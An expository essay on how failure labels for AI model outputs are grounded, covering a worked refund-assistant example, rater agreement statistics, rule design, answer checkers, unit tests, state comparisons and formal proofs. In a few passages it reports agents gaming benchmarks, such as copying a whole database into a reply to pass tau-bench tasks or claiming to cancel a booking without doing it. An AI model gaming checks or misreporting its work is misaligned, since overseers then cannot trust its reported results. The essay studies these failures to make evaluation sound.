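# Ground truth for labelling AI model outputs as failures: mechanical checks, outcomes and expert agreement

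## What a failure label is and what can stand behind it

An AI model's failure rate is the share of its outputs that count as failures. Companies use failure rates to choose between models and to judge whether one is ready for customers, and researchers use them to compare training methods and safety measures. To measure a failure rate, an evaluator runs the model on a set of inputs and decides whether each output is a failure or acceptable. That decision is the output's label, and the standard for judging whether the label is correct is its ground truth. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) defines ground truth as "the best available way to establish the condition" under assessment. The best available way can still be poor, so the reference label (the recorded label that people score models against) is sometimes wrong.

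A measured failure rate can depend heavily on how failures are labelled. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, using AI models to review a long list of candidate errors. When they changed only the instruction to the reviewing model and kept the model and evidence fixed, the share of candidates it confirmed as errors moved from 9.3% to 79.0%. When they kept a strict instruction and changed the reviewer, one model family flagged 54.8% of the sampled notes and another flagged 27.8% of the same notes. A report that a scribe "fails on 28% of notes" therefore reflects both the scribe and the reviewer, and readers can't tell from it how much each contributed.

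### The property, the rule and the label

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its AI assistant handles refund requests properly. Proper handling is the property of interest, but nobody can observe it directly in a transcript, so the shop writes a rule to stand in for it, such as "the assistant followed the refund policy in force that day". The label is the "failure" or "acceptable" that someone records after applying the rule to a transcript.

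A label can be wrong because the rule doesn't fully capture the property, or because someone misapplies the rule. For example, the rule above would pass an assistant that applied the policy correctly while insulting the customer. Even with a sound rule, a rater might misread the delivery date. Fixing the first error means adding rudeness to the rule, while fixing the second means applying the rule more carefully, and neither fix helps with the other error.

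Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a finer version of this division from political science. They start from a background concept (everything people might mean by "proper handling"), narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments such as guidelines and scoring rules, and then take measurements. They keep these levels apart mainly because debating what to measure requires different people from debating how to measure it. The shop's customers, for example, can contribute to the debate about what to measure without knowing anything about databases.

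### Three sources of ground truth for a refund

In each of 200 invented transcripts, a customer asks a refund assistant for their money back. The assistant is a language model that can issue refunds through the order system. The policy allows a refund within 14 days of delivery, and after that only if the item is faulty.

The shop could label the transcripts with a mechanical check, which is a program that returns pass or fail. The program would look in the order database and report a failure if there is no refund. The shop could also use an outcome label, which depends on what happened afterwards. It would wait 30 days and label the transcript a failure if the customer disputes the charge with the card company in that time. Or it could have a policy specialist read the transcript and the order record and decide whether the handling was correct.

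In transcript 57, a customer writes 40 days after delivery to return a coat that does not fit. The assistant apologises, tells the customer that the return qualifies, and refunds $80.

| Source | Question | Answer for transcript 57 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | Does the database show the refund? | Yes | Acceptable |
| Outcome | Did the customer dispute the charge within 30 days? | No | Acceptable |
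| Expert | Was the handling correct under the policy? | No: day 40, and the coat is not faulty | Failure |

Each label in this table is correct for its own question. Suppose the assistant had politely refused the refund, as the policy requires, and the customer had disputed the charge with the card company. All three labels would flip: the database would show no refund, a dispute would be on file, and the specialist would find nothing wrong.

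Over the whole set, the same assistant might have a failure rate of 16% according to the check (32 failures), 7% according to customer disputes (14 charges), and 20% according to the specialist (40 mishandled transcripts).

Medicine has long used the same three sources. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a surgical risk calculator, built from the records of 1,414,006 patients, whose predictions anyone could compare with recorded deaths and complications. No such record existed for a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, so the researchers compared its output with the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Dose calculations can be checked against a preset rule, without outcome records or expert judgment.

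### Counting the errors of a labeller

An evaluator has to pick one labeller as the reference to judge how good another is. Here, the specialist's label is the reference for judging the database check.

| | Specialist: failure | Specialist: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check: failure** | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| **Check: acceptable** | 16 | 152 | 168 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Failure is the positive class, just as disease is the positive result of a medical test. The definitions follow from that:

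- A false positive is an acceptable output that the check marks as a failure. There are 8, and correct refusals would be among them.
- A false negative is a failure that the check lets through. There are 16, including transcript 57.
- Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the check catches: 24/40, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes: 152/160, or 95%.
- Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are failures: 40/200, or 20%.

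The check missed 16 failures and raised 8 false alarms. These errors partly cancel, which makes its failure rate of 16% misleadingly close to the specialist's 20%. Raw agreement, the share of transcripts on which the two labels match, is not much help either. It is 88% here, but a program that marked every transcript acceptable would score 80%.

Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate this point with a hypothetical set of 100 clinical notes, on which an AI judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. The judge agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes, however many are unsafe. But its sensitivity is 90% if 50 notes are unsafe, because it catches 45 of them, and 0% if only five are unsafe, because it misses them all.

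Prevalence also affects how far a flag can be trusted. In the refund set, 24 of the check's 32 flags are real failures. If the same 40 failures occurred among 2,000 transcripts, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the check would still catch 24 but would also raise 98 false alarms, so only about one flag in five would be a real failure.

The direction of a check's errors matters as well as their number. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in business software, includes a small audit in which an auditor labelled 16 runs as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the results of the programmatic checks. The auditor and the checks agreed on 14 runs. The checks accepted the other two and the auditor rejected them, one because the agent made a payment when the request was only for a receipt. The researchers picked the 16 cases for diagnosis, so 14 out of 16 doesn't estimate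 how often such checks are right in general.

Many papers, particularly on coding, treat success as the positive class, which swaps each term above with its counterpart. The refund check would then have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this convention to compare automated tests of AI-written code with the verdicts of the software's maintainers. It calls a good patch that the tests reject a "false negative", which would be a false positive if failure were the positive class. It also uses "false positive rate" for a share of the patches that pass the tests, whereas the usual definition takes its denominator from the reference labels. Two published rates can therefore be compared only once the positive class and the denominator of each are known.

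### Raters can agree and be wrong

The discussion so far has treated the specialist's judgment as final. The obvious way to test that judgment is to have a second specialist label the same outputs and check whether the two agree. This measures reliability, which is how consistently raters give the same outputs the same labels. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure reliability while accounting for agreement by chance. Reliability differs from validity, which is how well the label matches the property it is meant to record.

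*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) shows that graders can agree without being right. Two graders that pass every submission agree 100% of the time but are useless. Similarly, two specialists at the shop could both work from last year's policy, which allowed returns for 60 days. Even if they read carefully and never conferred, both would wrongly mark transcript 57 acceptable. Adding a third specialist with the same document would only make the wrong label look more reliable.

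Labels can also go wrong before any rater sees the output. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses tests in which a language model plays the customer, and plays speakers of some dialects badly. A panel can then agree perfectly on how the agent did with the simulated customers and still be wrong about real ones, because, as Caban points out, the raters are agreeing on a distorted signal.

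Reliability still matters because frequent disagreement limits how valid the labels can be. If two specialists give opposite labels to the same transcript under a yes-or-no rule, at most one of them can be right. METR showed its maintainers human-written patches that the same projects had already accepted, and they accepted only about 68% of them. The setting may explain some of the rejections, since the issues were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, but the result is still a reason to doubt that expert verdicts are stable.

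Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on workplace tests, restates the standard view in test theory that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The database check is good evidence that money moved but weak evidence that the assistant followed the policy.

Those two readings can differ widely. τ-bench is a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written policies, and it scores runs largely by their end result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check the successful runs of three models for broken rules, false statements to the customer and ignored requests. They estimated that 27% to 78% of the successes had such violations. The range rests mainly on one model's judgement, though they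 also reviewed 131 cases by hand. Even the low end is far too high to read a τ-bench success as "handled correctly". The same problem appears in a later version of the benchmark. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found three retail runs in which the agent made changes to an order in a sequence that the policy forbids and still earned full marks, because the database ended up in the right state.

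### The objection that people make ground truth

Some researchers object to calling labels "right" or "wrong" at all. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call it a myth that every example has one correct interpretation. They had people label the relation between two terms in medical sentences. One sentence reports that, when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. Annotators split on whether it expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, which it does on a deep reading but not clearly on a shallow one. Aroyo and Welty regard the split as information about the sentence. They found that more detailed guidelines removed such splits but did not improve the labels, because the guidelines forced annotators into choices they might not have thought valid. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from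 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and still found a "consensus trap" in which the field treats human disagreement as technical noise.

Institutions shape labels too. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months watching managers in an American radiology department assess five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, and all five disappointed in the hospital's own pilots. The managers began to look into the labels. They learnt that the experts who labelled mammograms for one tool had looked only at the current image, when ignoring a patient's earlier images would be malpractice in daily work. Biopsies or long-term follow-up would have been stronger evidence on breast cancer, but for most cases the pilots relied on one radiologist's reading. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" said one manager. For a tool that sorts chest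 X-rays by urgency, the managers simply moved one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases went to the front of the queue. No patient's heart had changed. (The pilots cannot show whether the tools or the labels were at fault, since the hospital graded the tools largely against its own radiologists.)

Aroyo and Welty seem to go too far when they claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closest to agreement and consensus. If consensus made labels true, the two specialists with the outdated policy would be right about transcript 57. Aroyo and Welty do not quite treat consensus that way themselves. They report that medical experts marked causal relations that a sentence did not express, because the experts knew the relations were true. For training a machine, Aroyo and Welty prefer the crowd's more literal reading. That preference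 is a judgement about validity, meaning which label suits a purpose.

Someone chose the rule for assigning labels, and another choice would have given a different number. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) cite a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into five coarser types, trained again, and got 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for.

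Högberg and colleagues ask people who build ground truths to document their choices and, where possible, to build more than one and compare the results. This is easy to do for the refund assistant. The shop can publish 16%, 7% and 20% side by side, and state what each figure measures, which version of the policy applied and who read the transcripts. It can also keep every specialist's original label next to the final one, since some transcripts will be indeterminate, meaning that more than one label is reasonable under the rule. If the shop is choosing between two assistants, it can check whether the same one does better under all three sources, in which case the choice of ground truth doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the shop has to decide whether it cares most about completed refunds, undisturbed customers or its own policy, because more labelling can't settle that.

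## Defining failure before the outputs are read

The refund shop got three failure rates because it asked three different questions about the same transcripts. Before it labels any more, it has to pick one question and write down how a rater should answer it. That rule involves several seemingly minor choices, most of which can change the failure rate.

### The decisions, in order

The shop first chooses what to label: a single claim, an answer or a whole transcript. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every error they could find in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share web and file tasks. They found 295 errors, so the number of failures depends on whether the shop counts runs or errors. Smaller units are easier to judge, which is why annotators in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) decide only whether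 one output meets one criterion. But a shop that labels small units also needs a rule for combining them. If a transcript contains nine true statements and one false promise of a refund, only 10% of its claims are wrong, but most shops would call the whole transcript a failure.

The shop next decides which source settles each question. The order database is the best evidence of when a parcel arrived and how much money moved, and the specialist is the best judge of whether the policy allowed it. The shop can treat each source as final on those questions, as long as it does so consistently. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked language models 1,664 questions about the records of breast cancer patients. An automatic grader flagged 78 of the best model's answers as wrong, and an oncologist overruled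 it on 15 of them. The oncologist reviewed only flagged answers in this check, so the review could lower the failure rate but not raise it.

In the same review, the failure rate also depends on the severity threshold. The oncologist confirmed 63 errors, of which 48 were clinically significant and 15 were not. The failure rate is 4.7% by the automatic grader, 3.8% counting every confirmed error, and 2.9% counting only significant ones. All three rates are defensible, so the rule has to state the threshold in words that a rater can apply. Jarmak points out that a standard like "high quality" leaves the decision to the rater, whereas requiring every requested behaviour to be present gives two people the same thing to look for.

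A third grade for partial success adds another boundary for reviewers to disagree about. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists reviewed a program's verdicts of "correct", "partial" and "incorrect" on AI answers about cancer care. They disagreed on three of the 25 items they both saw, and each time one accepted "partial" and the other raised it to "correct". Three cases are very few, but they suggest that the line between "partial" and "correct" is hard to draw. A rule with only two labels has to count partial success as either a success or a failure.

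Refusals need their own line in the definition of failure because the policy may require them. Runs in which something stops the agent from finishing are harder to classify. Barke and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause. In about a fifth of the Magentic-One runs, safety policies or access restrictions had blocked the agent. In a third of the failed retail runs from τ-bench, the agent lacked information it needed. These runs count as failures because the agent did not complete the task, but many of them might pass under a rule based on whether the agent behaved properly.

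Two more labels cover the transcripts that fit neither "failure" nor "acceptable". "Cannot be judged" means that the rater lacks a fact on which the label depends. "Task is broken" means that no assistant could have succeeded, because of a fault in the test or the equipment. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), for example, the researchers removed runs that had failed only because of a timeout before they looked for the agent's mistakes. (An indeterminate item is different, because no evidence is missing.)

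Researchers who drop items should report how many, because the dropped items tend to be the hard ones. Saukkoriipi and colleagues had one oncologist label 1,927 questions twice, two months apart. The two labels matched on 87.4% of the questions, and the researchers dropped the rest. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the decisive error in each of 110 failed coding runs. The researchers kept the 86 runs on which at least two annotators had chosen the same step, and reported agreement for those 86. Dropping items made both sets cleaner, but it also means that models are scored on easier cases than they will face in use.

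### The refund rule in full

For the refund assistant, these decisions fit on one page. The shop calls this version 1.0 and puts a date on it.

| Decision | Wording |
|---|---|
| Unit | Give one label to each whole transcript, read together with the order record as it stood when the conversation ended. |
| Authority | The order database settles dates, prices and payments. The policy specialist settles whether the handling was correct. A later dispute with the card company does not change the label. |
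| Failure | The assistant (a) grants a refund that the policy forbids or refuses one that it allows, (b) refunds the wrong item or amount, (c) makes a false statement that could change what the customer pays, receives or does about this request, or (d) insults the customer. |
| Acceptable | Everything else, including clumsy wording and any mistake that the assistant puts right before the conversation ends. |
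| Time limit | Count the 14 days from delivery to the customer's first message about the return. |
| Partial success | If the customer makes several requests, one mishandled request makes the transcript a failure. |
| Refusals | A refusal is acceptable if the policy requires it and a failure if the policy allows the refund. Handing the customer to a human colleague is acceptable only when the assistant cannot see a fact that it needs. |
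| Cannot be judged | The transcript and record lack a fact on which the label depends. Write down which fact. |
| Task is broken | No assistant could have handled the request correctly, for example because the order system was down. |
| Reporting | Divide failures by failures plus acceptable transcripts. Publish the counts of the other two labels beside the result. |

Two boundary cases go with it:

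- **The late-night jacket.** At 11:50 pm on day 14, a customer asks to return an unworn jacket. The customer takes a while to find the order number, and the assistant issues the refund at 12:10 am on day 15. The label is acceptable, because the customer's first message came in time.
- **The wrong number of days.** On day 40, a customer asks to return shoes that do not fit. The assistant rightly refuses, but says that the limit is 10 days when it is 14. The label is acceptable, because the policy forbids this refund under either number and clause (c) covers only statements that could affect this request.

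Another shop might reasonably label the second transcript a failure, because the customer could have another parcel at home on day 12 and now believe it is too late to return it. Writing down how to label this case means that two raters will treat it alike and that a reader who disagrees with the choice can see it.

### When the rule comes after the result

Suppose the shop has decided to launch the assistant if it fails on fewer than 15% of transcripts. The specialist finds 40 failures in 200 transcripts, which is 20%. A manager reads the 40 and notices that 12 are refunds granted on day 15 or 16. Human clerks routinely grant these as goodwill, so the manager proposes to stop counting them. That leaves 28 failures, or 14%, so the assistant launches.

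The manager's argument has some merit, and it could have been part of the rule from the start. But only the failures were reread, and nobody checked the 160 acceptable transcripts for labels that were too lenient. Nobody would have mentioned goodwill if the first count had been 12%. People can shift a threshold towards the result they want in this way without being dishonest.

Jarmak describes the same problem in release tests for coding agents. A team that moves its threshold after seeing the result has turned the rule into "an explanation for a decision already made". It can also accept a fault in a release it favours and reject the same fault in another. Jarmak argues from engineering practice and does not measure how often this happens. Teams may still change a rule that proves too strict or too loose, in Jarmak's view, if they record the change as a new version and, where necessary,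 set a new baseline.

### The finding that people learn their criteria by grading

To write a rule in advance, people need to know what a failure looks like, and *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) found that they often don't. In the study, nine practitioners built tests for a language model that picked well-known names out of tweets. They chose criteria and marked outputs good or bad, while a tool called EvalGen searched for automatic checks that matched their marks.

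The criteria kept changing as people graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Several participants wanted to go back and change earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent.

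Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs, and they doubt that criteria ever settle. The first conclusion is convincing, at least for a first draft of the criteria. The evidence for their doubt is weaker, because each participant had at most 40 minutes, mostly on a task the researchers had supplied, and none was working from an established policy like the shop's. Shankar and colleagues reply that more time would not help, because the criteria were adapting to the particular outputs on the screen. That is a good reason to expect new criteria whenever the model changes. But the proper-noun case also supports the opposite view, because someone who relaxes "all" to "most" after seeing what the model produces can't easily tell whether they understand the task better or have lowered their standard.

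Some later methods deliberately draw criteria from outputs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds grading criteria during training as new errors appear. *RubricCraft* (2026), which looks for criteria where solutions diverge, cites the EvalGen study as its closest precedent. Drawing criteria from outputs makes sense for improving a model but is awkward for measuring a failure rate, since early and late outputs would be graded by different rules.

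### Pilot, freeze and fresh items

Teams usually settle the criteria on a pilot set of outputs. Raters label the set, discuss their disagreements and revise the criteria, and repeat this until the changes become minor. The team then dates and freezes the criteria and applies them to transcripts that were not in the pilot.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends piloting on a small random sample to test the written rule rather than the rater. The study found that much of the apparent rater error comes from ambiguity in the written rule. One participant in the EvalGen study suggested making everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. A random sample of that size can easily miss rare failures, so the pilot should also include some known awkward cases.

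Not every disagreement in the pilot calls for new wording. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, check for four causes when a language model's label differs from the reference label:

- The model misapplied a clear rule.
- The reference label is wrong or inconsistent.
- The rule is vague or contradicts itself, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The rule's underlying concept does not settle the question, so someone has to make a new decision.

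They rewrite the rule only when its wording is unclear and the same problem recurs in most of the cases they review. For the refund shop, a misread delivery date calls for more careful reading, while the policy's owner should decide whether a coat with a missing button is "faulty".

Tai and Li log each change to a rule with the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the expected effect. They then test the revised rule on held-out documents and make no further edits based on the results. When they tried this on two published rules for classifying political texts, the revisions reduced the targeted errors on the held-out documents, although some changes helped one language model and not another.

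A frozen rule can still depend on unwritten habits. One of the two rules in Tai and Li's study had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 among its original coders, after several rounds of training and revision. (Alpha and kappa are both 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level.) Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The last trial before a freeze should therefore use people who did not help to write the rule. The refund shop could borrow a specialist from another branch for this trial. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) went further by having three raters from outside the project apply the fixed guidelines to 5,004 reviews, after a trial and a revision.

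New kinds of failure will appear after the freeze. If the assistant starts offering vouchers in place of refunds, the specialist labels those transcripts under version 1.0 as well as the wording allows, and notes the problem for version 1.1. The shop has to relabel the old transcripts under version 1.1 to compare the two rounds.

### Why failure categories are harder

Once the shop has a failure rate, it will want to know what kinds of failure the rate includes. In transcript 57, the assistant told the customer that a late return qualified for a refund, and then paid it. The transcript contains both a false statement and a wrong decision. If each transcript can have only one category, someone has to decide which of the two to record.

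Raters tend to agree less about the category of a failure than about other features of it. In *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators of customer-service runs agreed almost perfectly on the step where a run went wrong (kappa 0.91), but their agreement on the category was only "fair". In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe agent runs. They matched the benchmark's final label 80% to 88% of the time on the type of real-world harm, and 60% to 72% of the time on the failure mode. Agreement can also vary widely between categories on the same list. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) compared Claude's labels with human ones and found that kappa ranged from 0.26 for one category to 0.80 for another, so a single average would have hidden the weak category.

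Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined one taxonomy in much more detail. Twelve language models solved school-level maths problems in eleven languages. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read each of 2,316 solutions beside the reference answer. It decided whether the answer was correct and quoted any evidence of three kinds of failure:

- Compositional collapse: the model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it.
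- Reasoning drift: the early steps are right, but a later error spreads through the rest.
- Format instability: the output breaks a required structure.

Failures with no such evidence went into a leftover category.

A program gave each failure one category by testing for the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. It tested for collapse first, and collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. But 50.1% of the failures (775 of 1,546) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift. When Beesetty tested for drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models.

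Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures across all possible testing orders. The label covers every failure with any sign of collapse when collapse is tested first, but only those with no sign of anything else when it is tested last. Beesetty withdrew the claim that collapse dominates and instead reports the share of failures with any evidence of collapse, which doesn't depend on the order.

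That share still depends on the judge. Native speakers, one for each language, reviewed 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. They also said whether the failure was a collapse in each of the 142 solutions they had marked wrong, and their agreement with the judge on this had a kappa of 0.093. The judge found collapse in 66.2% of these solutions and the speakers in 36.6%.

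This could mean the category is too vague for anyone to apply. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 solutions. Beesetty also reran the same model with the instructions the people had received.

| Who is compared, on whether a failure is a collapse | Solutions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First speakers and the judge, original instructions | 121 | 0.074 |
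| Second speakers and the judge, original instructions | 121 | 0.094 |
| Second speakers and the judge, original instructions | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second speakers and the judge, human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |

People applied the collapse category fairly consistently, and so did the model once it had their instructions. The original prompt had defined collapse more broadly, asked for evidence of every kind of failure, given no example, and told the model to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty can't say which of these differences mattered most. The judge's instructions mattered just as much in Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes.

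The table leaves out solutions marked "Unclear". The second speakers marked 21 of the 142 that way, and counting all 21 as collapse would lower the agreement between people to 0.467.

Some of the gap between the judge and the speakers came from broken tasks. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems left out the words "with spots", so the text supported an answer of 11% while the reference answer was 89%. Across the 32 affected solutions, the judge found collapse in 27, and the two rounds of speakers found it in 4 and 8. Over the whole sample, the judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first speakers. Without the round that contained those two problems, the ratio was 1.17.

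Beesetty's study covers one home-made category and eight underlying maths problems. Both rounds of speakers saw the same worked example, which may have steered them to the same narrow reading, so they could reach a kappa of 0.659 without being right. The ranking of models might also stay the same even if agreement on single solutions is low. Still, Beesetty recommends four checks that take little work: reordering the tests, reporting how often categories overlap, having people label a sample that includes the hard cases, and tracing any one-sided gap to the items behind it. The advice about hard cases comes from an early sample that showed no one-sided gap. That sample covered six languages, mostly those in which the models did best.

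A fixed program avoids errors caused by a bad prompt, but its labels can differ just as much from people's. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) used a program to sort wrong answers by comparing the passages a model cited with the passages that contained the answer. If the model cited the right passages and still answered wrongly, the program recorded an "integration" failure, meaning that the model had failed to combine the evidence. Two people, one of them Xia, then labelled 300 failures without seeing the program's labels. Their kappa with each other was 0.588. After they resolved their disagreements, the program's kappa with their final labels was 0.355.

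The program labelled 74 of the 300 failures "integration", but the final human labels put only 16 in that category, so at least 58 of the 74 were wrong by the human standard. Xia responds by using the program's labels only to describe broad patterns, but an error this one-sided doesn't average out in a larger sample.

Careful design can help annotators agree. Barke and colleagues give each failed run one category, based on the first error from which the agent does not recover, and settle doubtful cases with yes-or-no questions. Three annotators reached a mean kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, but those runs came from the three systems used to develop the categories, so agreement could be lower on other systems. In *ACCORD* (2026), annotators may assign several labels, each supported by a quotation from the log. They choose the main one by asking which cause they would fix if they could fix only one.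 Annotators can still disagree about the main category. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators assigned every category that applied and then picked a main one, on which their kappa was 0.62.

The refund shop can avoid most of this by recording every clause of its rule that a transcript breaks. Transcript 57 then counts under both (a) and (c), and the shares add up to more than 100%. If the managers insist on one main category, they should write the order of priority into the rule before freezing it. For instance, they might rank wrong refund decisions above false statements because wrong decisions cost the shop money directly.

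## Mechanical checks: tests, state comparisons and answer keys

Version 1.0 of the refund rule treats the order database as the authority on dates, prices and payments, so a program can apply that part of the rule without a specialist. Programs are cheap and fast to run, and most return the same verdict each time they check the same output. But they also repeat their mistakes. A program with the wrong refund window mislabels every transcript near the limit, while a specialist who misreads one delivery date gets only one label wrong.

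### Answer keys

The simplest mechanical check compares a model's answer with an answer key. A program finds the answer in the model's output, for instance by taking whatever follows the word "Answer", then puts the answer and the key in a standard format and tests whether they match. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on these programs, reports that changing only how a program finds the answer can shift scores on MATH, a set of maths problems, by up to 10 points.

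Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples where the key is "f(x) = 2 x" and the answer is "f(x)=2x", or where an interval ends in "+∞" in the key and "∞" in the answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested two common checkers, using GPT-4o to decide which answers matched the key. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they accepted only 92% and 95% of the correct answers on one set of maths problems, and 78% and 86% on another. *Checking the Checkers* reports that between 35% and 58% of correct answers are accepted on general science questions.

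These errors distort the results of good models most. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the checker accepts 86% of correct answers. The model then scores about 77%, so its failure rate looks like 23% when it is really 10%, and more than half of its recorded failures are the checker's mistakes. (Some mismatches are fair. If the task told the model to use a particular format, ignoring it is a real failure.)

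A program that looks for the key anywhere in the response is more likely to mark wrong responses as correct. If the key is "refundable", the response "The ticket is not refundable" passes, and so does a response that lists every possible answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by copying the whole database into its reply.

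The answer key can also be wrong, and better matching of answers to the key doesn't fix that. *Checking the Checkers* cites estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked steps from maths solutions.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with what the code should do. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that relies on unit tests, pairs problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the fixes that the projects adopted. The model sees the report and the old code but not the tests, and its patch (its proposed change to the code) has to pass all of them. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything that already worked.

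The projects' developers wrote these tests for one particular fix, so the tests can require things that the report never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In the first, the developers' fix added a function called "get_annotation" and the tests import it by name, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. In the second, the developers had fixed three problems at once. The task describes only one of them but the tests cover all three, so a model that does exactly what it was asked still fails.

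Tests can also be too weak, because they only cover the cases someone thought of. KernelBench, for example, checks code for graphics processors by running it on random numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that it varied the numbers but never the shape or memory layout of the data, so code that would break on other layouts passed. They estimate that this inflated the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points.

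### Comparing final states

A state comparison checks the state in which an agent leaves a database, a set of files or a website, regardless of the steps the agent took. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, each task comes with a list of correct actions. The check can compare the database after the agent's run with the one those actions would produce.

A state comparison lets an agent take any route to the right result, and it stops an agent from passing just by claiming success. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the database precedence over the conversation, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. In one of their banking examples, a customer gives a date of birth but the agent never logs an identity check. One checking program accepted the conversation as proof of identity and passed the run. The benchmark's official check looked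 only at the database and failed the run.

A state comparison can catch errors only in the things it compares, which is how the retail runs in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* earned full marks despite a forbidden sequence of changes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the program checks only the places along the way, a driving route passes too. The benchmark scores the final state on about 27 points per task. The paper also looks for scoring errors, both wrong work that passes and correct work that loses marks, for example over harmless formatting.

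State comparisons also go out of date when they depend on something outside the test. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in the original OSWorld no longer worked because the live websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

### Formal proofs

Proof checkers come closest to a check that can't be wrong. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, someone writes a theorem as a formal statement, and a program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, requires Lean proofs in a benchmark of open maths problems. It considered asking for concrete objects that a program could test, such as a graph or a polynomial, but found that such tests can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones.

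The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not say what the mathematician meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Here are three attempts to state it, put into words, for a continuous function f on a compact set K:

| Version | Statement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K is not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | None |
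| Missing condition | Some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | False if K is empty |
| Swapped order | If K is not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x). | Trivially true: take x = y |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. A benchmark that used the second version would fail every model, and one that used the third would credit models with proving a famous theorem when they had proved something trivial.

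Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks for faulty statements. Their programs found 398 faults that a machine could certify, such as a theorem with a counterexample. This count doesn't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and half of the faults come from one benchmark's misuse of axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The programs also can't check whether a sound statement means what was intended.

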